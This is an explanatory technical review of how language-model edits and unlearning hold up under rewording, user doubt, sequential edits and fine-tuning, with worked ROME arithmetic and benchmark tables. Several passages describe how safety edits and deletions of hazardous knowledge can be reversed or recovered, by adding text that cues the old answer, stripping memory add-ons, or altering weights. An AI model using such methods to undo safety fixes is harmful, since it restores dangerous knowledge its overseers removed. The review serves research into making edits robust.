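# Do model edits last? How edits and deletions in language models hold up under rewording, further editing, fine-tuning and attempts to reverse them

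## What is a model edit, and what could undo it?

A model edit is a small change to a trained language model that alters one fact or behaviour and should leave everything else alone. Developers make edits to correct a mistake, update an old fact, delete dangerous knowledge or stop a harmful behaviour. They edit mainly because it is faster and cheaper than retraining. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of LLaMA at 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and more than $2.4 million. In the paper's own tests on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, one common editing method took about two-thirds of a second per edit.

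After a model is edited, users reword their questions, and developers add more edits, train the model for new tasks and compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Some people will also try to undo the edit on purpose. An edit that works at first may not survive all this, which matters a great deal if someone is relying on it as a safety fix.

For example, Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited a false fact about Windows Mobile 6.5, a Microsoft operating system for phones, into a language model. Researchers often use false facts because the model is unlikely to have learned them elsewhere. Given the prompt "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by", the original model ranked "Microsoft" first with a probability of 0.258, ahead of "Nokia" at 0.201. After the edit, it gave "Apple" a probability of 0.992 and "Microsoft" less than 0.001. Wen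 and Zhang then fine-tuned the model, which means they continued its training on new data, in this case ordinary web text. After less than one pass through that text, "Intel" ranked first at 0.183, ahead of "Apple" at 0.126. By 1.6 passes, "Apple" had dropped out of the top three, and fine-tuning never brought "Microsoft" back to the top. "Intel" stayed first even when Wen and Zhang removed every passage containing the prompt's keywords from the training text.

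### Where the edit goes

GPT-2 XL is a transformer with 48 layers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, through the layers in order. Each layer adds to the hidden state the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the output of the MLP, or feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix that lengthens it, typically to four times its original length, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to its original length. Most edits change this second matrix, W.

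The idea that an MLP works as a memory comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which showed that its equations nearly match those of a key-value store. The paper's conjecture was that each key picks up a pattern in the text and each value represents the tokens likely to follow. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer in these terms. Editing research uses a coarser version, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. There the key k is the whole vector that enters W, and the value v = Wk is the whole vector that comes out. At the end of the words "Windows Mobile 6.5", the key roughly identifies the product, and the value carries properties of it, such as its maker. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.)

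To choose which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, the "locate" step in the family of methods called locate-then-edit. They ran a factual prompt normally, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, so that the model tended to lose the answer. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one clean hidden state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the states with the largest effect, apart from those just before the answer, were at the subject's last token in the middle layers. Restoring the MLP output there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

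*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that locating a fact by tracing gives limited guidance on which layer to edit. An edit can therefore succeed at a layer that isn't the only one storing the fact, and other layers may still contribute to the old answer.

### The ROME update

Wen and Zhang made their Apple edit with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method Meng and colleagues introduced. It replaces W with

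W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

Here k∗ is the key for the subject. ROME computes it by placing the subject's name after about 50 short random texts and averaging the resulting keys, so that the edit does not depend on one lead-in. The vector v∗ is the value the layer should return for that key after the edit. An optimiser searches for a v∗ that makes the model answer "Apple", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Windows Mobile 6.5 is a". The old matrix returns Wk∗, so v∗ − Wk∗ is the change the edit must make to the layer's output.

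The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer receives when the model processes ordinary text. It equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are such keys, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, shifts the change away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the top of the fraction is a column times a row, which gives a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind. The bottom is a single number that sets the scale.

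Multiplying W′ by k∗ confirms that the edit works: the fraction reduces to v∗ − Wk∗, and the total is exactly v∗. For any other key q the result is

W′q = Wq + s(v∗ − Wk∗), where s = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The number s measures how much q overlaps with the edited key. The edit applies in full at s = 1 and has no effect at s = 0.

A two-dimensional example shows the consequences. Suppose W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), where the top row gives the score for Microsoft and the bottom row gives the score for Apple. Suppose also that C is the identity matrix, so C⁻¹ drops out of the formula. The subject's key is k∗ = (1, 0), for which W returns (1, 0), scoring Microsoft higher. The edit should make it return v∗ = (0, 1) instead. The difference between the new and old outputs is (−1, 1). The update adds this difference to the first column of W, so W′ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

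| Key | Overlap s | Scores before (Microsoft, Apple) | Scores after (Microsoft, Apple) | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Apple |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.4, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | Apple |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.4, 0 | 0.8, 0.6 | Microsoft |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Microsoft |

The edit holds if a rewording of the question produces the key (0.8, 0.6), but the old answer returns if it produces (0.6, 0.8), even though the weights haven't changed since the edit. This happens because the second column of W also supported "Microsoft", and the edit didn't change that column. In real models, keys have thousands of dimensions and many layers feed into the answer, so the cut-off is much less sharp, but the arithmetic in the edited layer is the same.

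### Other ways to edit

ROME writes one fact at a time, while MEMIT, introduced by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs. MEMIT changes a layer by Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where K₁ holds all the new keys side by side, R holds the gaps between the new values and the layer's current outputs, and C₀ is a weighted version of C. A larger weight protects old knowledge better but makes the new facts fit less closely. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

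*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) confines the weight change Δ to a null space. The method collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and computes a projection P that removes any part of the change that would act on those keys. Then ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, and the layer returns the same values for those facts. In the two-dimensional example, protecting the key (0, 1) would mean that only the first column may change. In practice the values can shift slightly, because directions with exactly zero weight are rare and the method counts those below a small threshold as zero. The guarantee also covers only the keys in the sample. An extra term protects earlier edits from later AlphaEdit edits, but the formula does not protect edits from later training.

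Hypernetwork editors train a small auxiliary network to produce the weight change. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, which starts from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would push the weights to fit the correction. Fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, so MEND learns to turn that gradient into a change that also works for rephrasings and leaves unrelated answers alone. MEND combines multiple edits by adding their changes together, but the changes can partly cancel. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) introduces MALMEN, which instead solves a least-squares problem, much as MEMIT does, to find one change that has nearly the intended effect on every key.

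Memory-based editors leave the model's weights unchanged. SERAC, introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), stores edits in a cache. A classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of a cached edit. If it is at least 0.5, a second, smaller model answers instead of the original. GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a stored hidden state as its key, a replacement value and a radius, and the replacement applies only when an input's hidden state is within that radius of the key. Such edits do not gradually weaken as an edit to the weights might, but the old answer remains in the model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can recover it by removing the add-on.

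### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. An edit replaces an old answer with a specific new one, whereas unlearning often supplies no replacement. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) compared three common methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the correct next token less likely in texts about the unwanted topic. It easily goes too far and can damage the model's ability to handle normal language. To counter this, gradient difference also trains the model to keep predicting unrelated text well. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the hidden states at a chosen layer when the input concerns the unwanted topic, and uses unrelated text to limit other changes to the model.

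Kolbeinsson and colleagues scored these methods on WMDP, a set of four-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The ideal score is 25%, the same as guessing. They also say unlearning should be deep enough that adversaries and probes cannot extract the knowledge, but a multiple-choice score cannot show whether it is.

### How researchers score an edit

Model edits have three standard tests. Edit success is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the editing prompt. Paraphrase success measures the same thing on rewordings of that prompt. Specificity, also called locality, checks whether the model's answers about unrelated facts have stayed the same.

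An editor can do well on two of these and fail the third. On CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that Meng and colleagues built for their ROME paper, plain fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-J scored 100% on edit success and 96.6% on paraphrases. But on questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the score fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9% on the same tests. Damage shows up mostly in close neighbours of the edited subject, so testing on randomly chosen facts can miss it. An older benchmark, zsRE, draws its unrelated facts at random, and every editor that Meng and colleagues tried on GPT-2 XL scored within about one percentage point of the unedited model on them.

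The definition of success also varies, sometimes within a single paper, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. On zsRE, Meng and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer was the model's top choice. On CounterFact, the new answer only had to be more likely than the original one. In the Windows Mobile case, the top three answers after 1.2 passes of fine-tuning were Intel (0.170), Nokia (0.051) and Apple (0.049). The edit still counts as a success by the CounterFact rule, because Apple was more likely than Microsoft, but it would fail the zsRE rule because Intel came first. Mitchell and colleagues combine the editing prompt and its rephrasings into one "edit success" figure in their MEND paper, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues give partial credit for matching tokens.

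Most of these scores are also measured just after the edit. Hartvigsen and colleagues add an edit retention rate, which rechecks earlier edits after later ones, and Wen and Zhang argue that researchers should also retest edits after fine-tuning.

### Changing the key, changing the matrix

The edited layer computes W′k, so changing either the key k or the matrix W′ can undo an edit there. A new prompt changes the key, whether it rewords the question, puts a long conversation before it, or comes from a deliberate search for a phrasing that gets the old answer. The edited weights stay the same, so the edit's effect depends on how much the new key overlaps with k∗.

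Later edits change the same matrix. Under the ROME formula, a second edit shifts the value at the first edit's key in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. One such shift may be harmless, but thousands can add up.

Fine-tuning changes the matrix too, and it comes in two main forms. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, including those in lower layers, so the same prompt may also produce a different key. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the second form, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) writes the addition to a frozen matrix W₀ as the product BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. With an inner width of 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Freezing W₀ keeps every edited weight in place, but the layer now computes (W₀ +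 BA)k, so BA can still cancel the edit. If the developer has kept BA separate, removing it brings the edit back. Undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the weights.

Compression changes the matrix without training the model on anything new. Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. In the two-dimensional example, pruning the lower-left entry of W′ would give the key (1, 0) a score of zero for both companies. Someone who wants to undo an edit can also alter the matrix directly, without new training data.

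### Persistence, erasure, reversal and removal

An edit persists if its effect is still there after a change of prompt or a later change to the model. Erasure means that the edited answer is gone, whatever replaces it. Reversal is erasure in which the original answer returns. The Windows Mobile edit was erased but not reversed, since the model's answer changed from "Apple" to "Intel". Wen and Zhang saw the same pattern on average across their 50 ROME edits, where the model usually moved to a related but wrong answer.

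With a third row in W for Intel, the two-dimensional example can produce either outcome. Suppose the key (1, 0) scores 0 for Microsoft, 1 for Apple and 0.2 for Intel after the edit. Fine-tuning that moves these scores to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 erases the edit, because Intel now scores highest. Fine-tuning that moves them to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 reverses it, because Microsoft is again the top answer. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, measure the two outcomes separately for this reason. In one of their attempts to undo ROME edits in Llama 3 8B, the edited answer survived in about 6% of cases, the original returned in 80%, and the remaining cases, roughly 14%, ended with some other answer.

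How bad each outcome is depends on what the edit was for. If the edit corrected a fact, erasure is already a failure, since a user who gets "Intel" is no better off than one who gets the outdated answer. The danger in deleting a recipe for a toxin is reversal, and it may do no harm if the model gives some other wrong answer instead.

Removal is a stronger condition than any of these. Knowledge is removed if nobody can recover it from the weights, and hidden if it is still there but the model does not show it. Wen and Zhang take the low probability of "Microsoft" after fine-tuning as a sign that ROME erases old knowledge well. That low probability is good evidence against reversal on that prompt, but little evidence of removal. In the two-dimensional example, the edit works perfectly on its own prompt, yet the key (0.6, 0.8) still retrieves "Microsoft". Setting the upper-right entry of W′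 to zero would permanently remove the old answer, but it would also remove the correct answer for every other Microsoft product whose key points that way.

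## Does an edit hold when the question is worded differently?

An edit usually survives a light rewording of the question. It fails more often when the prompt uses another name for the subject or mentions the old answer, when the user keeps disputing the new answer, or when the model has to infer the answer from the edited fact. In each case, the new prompt changes the key that enters the edited layer.

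### Paraphrases and renamed subjects

In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) edited single facts into Llama 2 7B, such as the false claim that Slovenia belongs to Antarctica. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. ROME scored 100% on the editing prompt but 63.8% on paraphrases of it. Meng and colleagues had reported a much higher paraphrase score for ROME on GPT-J, but they used the looser CounterFact rule for success.

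When Yan and colleagues replaced the subject's name with a synonym, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", ROME's success rate was 62.6%. The rate was 89.8% when they added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text to the prompt, and 13.7% when they shuffled the tokens of the name, so that "Slovenia" became "ia Sloven". MEMIT did better on all three tests, at 73.4%, 94.3% and 32.0%. Few users will type a shuffled name, so the results for synonyms and added text matter more in practice.

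### Why a renamed subject misses the edit

The lead-in texts that ROME uses to compute k∗ all end with the same form of the subject's name. Yan and colleagues measured how close the keys for other wordings are to k∗, using the product kₛᵀC⁻¹k∗, where kₛ is the key for the new wording. This product is proportional to the overlap s in the ROME formula, and they scaled it so that the original key scores 1. Synonyms and shuffled names generally scored below 0.4, and some scored no higher than a random key. For long texts, the overlap ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

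A partial overlap often doesn't change the answer, because the layer then adds only a fraction of the change to the old value. Suppose the original answer leads the new one by 2.3 points in the model's raw scores. If only those two answers compete, the original has a probability of about 91%. To give the new answer the same lead, the edit has to shift the difference by 4.6 points. If the rest of the model passes the change on in proportion, an overlap of 0.4 shifts it by only 1.84 points. The original answer still leads by 0.46 points, with a probability of about 61%.

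A stronger edit could make up for the weak overlap. In this example, it would need to shift the scores by 11.5 points at full overlap. But a change that large would also affect unrelated subjects with similar keys, and Yan and colleagues found many of them. For example, a passage about career assists that ends in "Kobe" produces a key close to the one for Michael Jordan. An edit strong enough to work for every way of naming Jordan could therefore change the model's answers about Kobe Bryant.

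### A mention of the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied prompts that bring up the old answer before asking the question. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts about the fact but returns to the original answer after such a text. They tried three kinds:

- a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, up to three sentences long
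- the old answer repeated several times
- a question that contains the old fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", placed before "The President of the United States is"

They applied seven editors to Llama 3 8B Instruct and to the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct. The editors were fine-tuning, MEND, ROME, r-ROME (a revised version of ROME), MEMIT, PMET (a relative of MEMIT) and AlphaEdit. One measure was the share of cases in which the model's output matched the original answer. Another was the share in which the original answer was more likely than the new one, even if a third answer was more likely than both. The table gives the first measure for Llama 3 on facts from CounterFact, next to edit success on the cases used for the Wikipedia test.

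| Editor | Edit success (%) | Original answer after a Wikipedia summary (%) | After repetition (%) | After a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 98.3 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 100 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| r-ROME | 96.6 | 55.0 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 94.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

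AlphaEdit passed the usual test every time, but the original answer came back in 72.5% of cases after a Wikipedia summary was added. This rate does not show how many AlphaEdit edits are superficial overall, because Xie and colleagues chose test cases that showed the effect. They took facts that the unedited model knew, edited each one with ROME, and kept the cases in which an added text brought the original answer back. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results, so edits that held up under all three methods were left out.

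AlphaEdit, PMET and r-ROME played no part in that selection, so their high rates do show that a text that brings back the original answer after one editor's change often does so after another's. The ranking of editors is less reliable. On Qwen2.5 14B, for instance, MEMIT did worse than AlphaEdit, and its original answers returned in 74.2% of cases after a summary and 79.5% after repetition. Fine-tuning and MEND look relatively good on Llama 3, but they also changed about half of the answers to nearby questions that should have stayed the same. The repetition test is also flawed because repeating a name tends to make any language model, edited or not, produce it again.

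### How the old answer comes back

To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran the same prompt through an edited model with and without the added text. They copied the hidden state of one token at one layer from the run with the text into the run without it, to see how the final probabilities changed. Copying the state at the subject's last token had an effect mostly in early layers, where it made the new answer less likely. Copying the state at the prompt's last token had an effect mostly in later layers, where it made the original answer more likely than the new one.

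Xie and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which words that state makes most likely. The added text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, for example in layers 5 to 15, but the original answer still ranked below it there. A drop in the overlap with k∗, like the one Yan and colleagues measured for long texts, would weaken the edit in this way.

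The original answer returns later, through attention. At the last token of the prompt, the later MLPs tended to lower its probability, while a few attention layers raised it sharply. Xie and colleagues looked at the individual heads that make up each attention layer. They picked out those whose output, read through the logit lens, gave the original answer a probability above 10%, and set their output to zero. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, the average probability of the original answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and that of the new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. Across the three models and two editors, the original answer lost between 16 and 25 percentage points, and the new one gained between 3 and 14. The original answer was still more probable than the new one on average in every setting, so these heads explain only part of the effect.

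ROME and MEMIT change only MLP matrices, so the attention heads keep their original weights. Xie and colleagues argue that these heads contain the original knowledge. They split each head's output matrix into directions and found that a small share of them together pointed to the original answer. In a Llama 3 model edited with ROME, removing the most important 10% of directions lowered the original answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6%.

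A simpler explanation, though, is that the heads could be copying the old answer from the prompt, since all three kinds of text bring it up. Xie and colleagues also found similar heads at work in a small test of unlearning, but copying is a less obvious explanation there because an automated search had produced the added text.

### Doubt over several turns

A user can also dispute the new answer directly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, tested this on real mistakes instead of invented facts. They collected about 2,000 questions that each of three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3) got wrong, and corrected the answers with seven methods. They then told the model "Your answer to the original question is wrong" and asked it to confirm the new answer with yes or no, for example whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest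 point of Trinidad and Tobago. They repeated this for up to ten turns. The robustness score is the share of "yes" answers in each turn.

On Llama 2, the score fell sharply for every method. On Llama 3 and Mistral, ROME and MEMIT kept fairly high scores that barely changed over ten turns. GRACE and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt, corrected the most mistakes at the start but did poorly when their answers were doubted. LoRA also did poorly, so changing the weights does not guarantee robustness.

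In-context editing is weak against a user's doubt because the prompt then contains both the new fact and the user's denial of it, while the weights still favour the old answer. With GRACE, a longer conversation can move the hidden state out of range of the stored edit. GRACE also did badly in the same study when the question changed form without any expression of doubt, which fits this explanation.

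Part of the drop may be unrelated to editing, since some models give in to users easily, whatever the source of their knowledge. A model that answers "yes" to everything would also get a perfect score. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, avoided this problem by having the model produce the answer itself. They edited 150 CounterFact facts into Llama 2 7B, one at a time. With ROME, the model gave the new answer in only 1.3% of cases after a prompt that cast doubt on it, and in 23.3% after a prompt claiming that the old answer was right. With in-context editing, the figures were 0% and 4%. The prompt that cast doubt is repetitive and often leads models to repeat its words, which may account for some of the failures.

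### Questions that follow from the edited fact

Edited models often fail to judge a new fact as true, even when they can state it. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used nine locate-then-edit methods to make 2,000 edits per dataset, then asked the models whether the new facts were true or false. On CounterFact facts in Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT had an edit success of 93.4%, but the model judged the new fact to be true in only 37.3% of cases. All nine methods scored between 27% and 37.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models usually rejected the new fact. A likely reason is that the optimiser chooses v∗ to make the model produce the new answer, such as "English" for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, and not to make it reply "true" when asked to judge the fact.

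Liu and colleagues also had the models complete negated prompts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On CounterFact facts in Llama 3 8B, the models still gave the new answer in 67% to 77% of cases, depending on the editing method. Liu and colleagues conclude that an edit ties the subject to a word, largely regardless of the words in between. The evidence is mixed, because on another of their four datasets the same models gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts. Unedited models may also handle such prompts badly, so the true-or-false test is more convincing.

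Harder questions combine the edited fact with others. After correcting the founder of Fiat to Giovanni Agnelli, for example, Huang and colleagues asked for the founder's nationality, then the capital of his country, in chains of up to six facts. Most editing methods left the models worse at such questions than before the edit. Only in-context editing helped, and the gain was slight. The unedited models got some of these questions right despite not knowing the founder, perhaps because they had memorised the final answers.

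*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) attributes the problem to editors treating each fact as an isolated unit in certain MLP layers. To give the nationality of Fiat's founder, a model must retrieve the founder and then his nationality. An edit that makes the model output the founder's name does not ensure that later layers can use it for the second lookup. The paper proposes an editor, MCircKE, that identifies the parts of the model involved in such a chain and updates only those parts.

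### Edits that cover more wordings

Yan and colleagues try to fix the problem by changing the keys. Their Robust Edit Pathway (REP) adds a small module just before the edited matrix, trained to move the keys for many wordings of the subject towards k∗. A gate switches the module on or off for each token, so most other keys stay as they are.

REP raised ROME's success on renamed subjects in Llama 2 7B from 61.0% to 88.0% for wordings that the module was trained on, and from 62.6% to 75.5% for new ones. Success on ordinary paraphrases rose only from 63.8% to 66.9%. Specificity fell slightly, from 96.1% to 94.6%. The largest gain that Yan and colleagues report, 66.4 percentage points, is for shuffled names that the module was trained on. They tested one edit at a time, so it is unclear how well the method would work with thousands of edits.

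Scialanga and colleagues' method, SAKE, changes the hidden state in the last layer and leaves the weights alone. For each edit, another language model writes about 100 paraphrases of the prompt, and can also write prompts whose answers follow from the new fact. SAKE records the model's hidden states for these prompts without and with extra instructions that lead the model to the new answer. It computes a map, h → Ah + b, that gives the states without the instructions the same mean and covariance as the states with them. When a user's prompt is close enough to the recorded ones, SAKE applies the map before the model chooses its next word.

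The table compares SAKE on Llama 2 7B with ROME and with ActAdd, a simpler method that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state.

| Test | ROME (%) | ActAdd (%) | SAKE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 68.2 | 33.7 | 82.0 |
| Other names for the subject | 47.7 | 47.7 | 53.3 |
| Prompt that casts doubt on the new answer | 1.3 | 82.7 | 92.0 |
| Prompt that says the old answer is right | 23.3 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
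| Two-step questions (first type) | 27.5 | 9.6 | 44.3 |
| Specificity | 93.5 | 81.5 | 85.6 |

ActAdd resists doubt nearly as well as SAKE, even though it does much worse on paraphrases. This suggests that SAKE's resistance to doubt comes mainly from correcting the hidden state each time the model answers, and less from covering more wordings. SAKE also applies this correction after the attention heads that brought back the old answer in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

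The wider coverage helps more with paraphrases, but only with the full map. When Scialanga and colleagues kept the same recorded prompts but matched only the mean, success on paraphrases fell from 82.0% to 40.7%.

Giving a weight editor more examples did not work as well as SAKE. Scialanga and colleagues added ten prompts that follow from the new fact to each MEMIT edit, but MEMIT still did worse than ROME on two-step questions and on questions that used another name for the subject. SAKE got fewer than half of the two-step questions right on Llama 2. It also does not handle reversed questions, such as which company Giovanni Agnelli founded.

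### Models that reason before they answer

Newer models often write out a chain of thought before answering, which gives them more chances to repeat the old fact. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested single edits in one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The edited model wrote freely, and another model judged whether its answer had the right meaning.

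| Method | Original question (%) | Rewordings (%) | Questions that follow from the fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36 | 42 | 18.0 |
| MEND | 36 | 42 | 15.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 24 | 8.9 |
| GRACE | 31 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Retrieval (SCR) | 85 | 84 | 41.9 |

None of the editors reached 50% on the original question, and GRACE scored no better on rewordings than the unedited model. Ren and colleagues examined individual failures and found that an edited model could produce the right next word but then return to the outdated fact in its reasoning. Sometimes the model generated a plausible explanation that kept its reasoning consistent.

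*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that had learned a new fact through training. Some answered correctly without a chain of thought but failed with one. Their chains of thought included the new fact but labelled it "fictional" and went back to what the models had learned in pre-training. Llama 3.1, which wrote shorter chains of thought, lost less accuracy. The paper attributes the problem to implausible test facts, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan. Real corrections may therefore hold up better than these tests suggest, although the outdated facts they replace can also have strong support in the training data.

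Editing can also damage a model's reasoning. *CRANE* (2026) found that in reasoning models that take both images and text, fine-tuning and LoRA make deep enough changes for an edit to carry over to new questions, but they also break the format of the model's chain of thought. GRACE and in-context editing avoid such deep changes, but their edits do not carry over.

The retrieval method in the table, SCR, did far better than any of the editors. It stores new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the prompt, so the model can use them throughout its reasoning. Ren and colleagues saw the same advantage in ordinary chat models, including Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 14B, the largest they tried. But they did not test what happens when a user disputes the answer, and in-context editing did badly at this in Huang and colleagues' study.

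## Do earlier edits survive later ones?

Earlier edits survive if each later change takes them into account, but most common editing methods do this only partly or not at all. When these methods add edits one after another (sequential editing), later edits can overwrite earlier ones while the model otherwise works as before, or the changes can accumulate until the whole model breaks down.

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) saw both failures with AlphaEdit. They added 3,000 zsRE facts to each of three models and had the models write out their answers. General ability in the table is the average score on five ordinary benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and translation.

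| Model | Edit success after 3,000 edits (%) | General ability before (%) | General ability after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5 | 57.3 | 54.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.3 | 44.8 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7 | 58.5 | 16.3 |

About a third of the edits to Llama 3 did not work at the end, but the model was nearly as capable as before. Mistral and Qwen broke down and lost their edits. A developer would quickly notice a broken model and could go back to a saved copy. Overwritten edits are easier to miss, so overwriting is the more worrying failure for a safety edit.

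### How one edit disturbs another

The ROME formula shows how much a new edit changes an earlier one. Suppose for simplicity that C is the identity matrix and every key has length one. An earlier edit has made W return v₁ for the key k₁. A new edit should make k₂ return v₂, so ROME changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v₂ − Wk₂)k₂ᵀ

Multiplying by k₁ gives the earlier edit's new output:

W′k₁ = v₁ + (v₂ − Wk₂)(k₂ᵀk₁)

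The term v₂ − Wk₂ is the new edit's residual, the change it has to make at its own key. The term k₂ᵀk₁, the dot product of the two keys, is the overlap s from the general ROME formula.

In the two-dimensional example, the Apple edit left W with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the key (1, 0) scores 0 for Microsoft and 1 for Apple. If a later edit changes a related product, whose key is (0.6, 0.8), to return (1, 0), which is 1 for Microsoft and 0 for Apple, the Apple edit's scores change too. The related product currently returns (0.8, 0.6), so the residual is (0.2, −0.6). The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so the Apple edit's scores shift by 0.6 times the residual, from (0, 1) to (0.12, 0.64). Apple's lead falls from 1 to 0.52, so the edit still holds. One more edit, setting the key (0.6, −0.8) to return (1, 0), would move the scores to (1.23, 0.18) and change the answer back to Microsoft.

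Some of this damage is avoidable. A matrix with rows (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75) returns exactly (0, 1) for the key (1, 0) and (1, 0) for the key (0.6, 0.8), so an editor that solved for those two edits together could keep both intact. But no matrix can satisfy all three edits, because a matrix whose keys have two numbers can store freely chosen values for only two independent keys. Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 numbers, which leaves room for thousands of edits, but the model's ordinary knowledge has to fit in the same space.

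### What AlphaEdit protects

AlphaEdit's projection P keeps the layer's values almost unchanged for the sampled Wikipedia facts, whose keys form K₀. Fang and colleagues build P from the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01, which are directions along which those keys have very small components. These eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix U, and P = UUᵀ.

Earlier edits get no such guarantee, because their keys are not in K₀ and AlphaEdit never updates P. Instead, the method chooses Δ to minimise

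‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The last term penalises changes to earlier edits but does not rule them out.

The projection can even make earlier edits more vulnerable, because it confines all edits to the same limited set of directions. In the two-dimensional example with the key (0, 1) protected, every edit has to change the first column of W, which stores the Apple edit. To make (0.6, 0.8) produce exactly (1, 0), that column would have to change by (0.33, −1). The scores for the Apple edit would then be 0.33 for Microsoft and 0 for Apple, so the old answer would return. With the two penalty terms, the Apple edit keeps scores of (0.05, 0.85), but the new edit makes only about 15% of its intended change.

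In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how well early edits made with AlphaEdit survive later ones. They added CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time and checked the first 100 again after 2,000 edits. Edit success on those 100 had fallen by 53% and paraphrase success by 34%. These figures could be percentage points or relative falls, but for edit success the two are nearly the same if almost all 100 edits worked at first.

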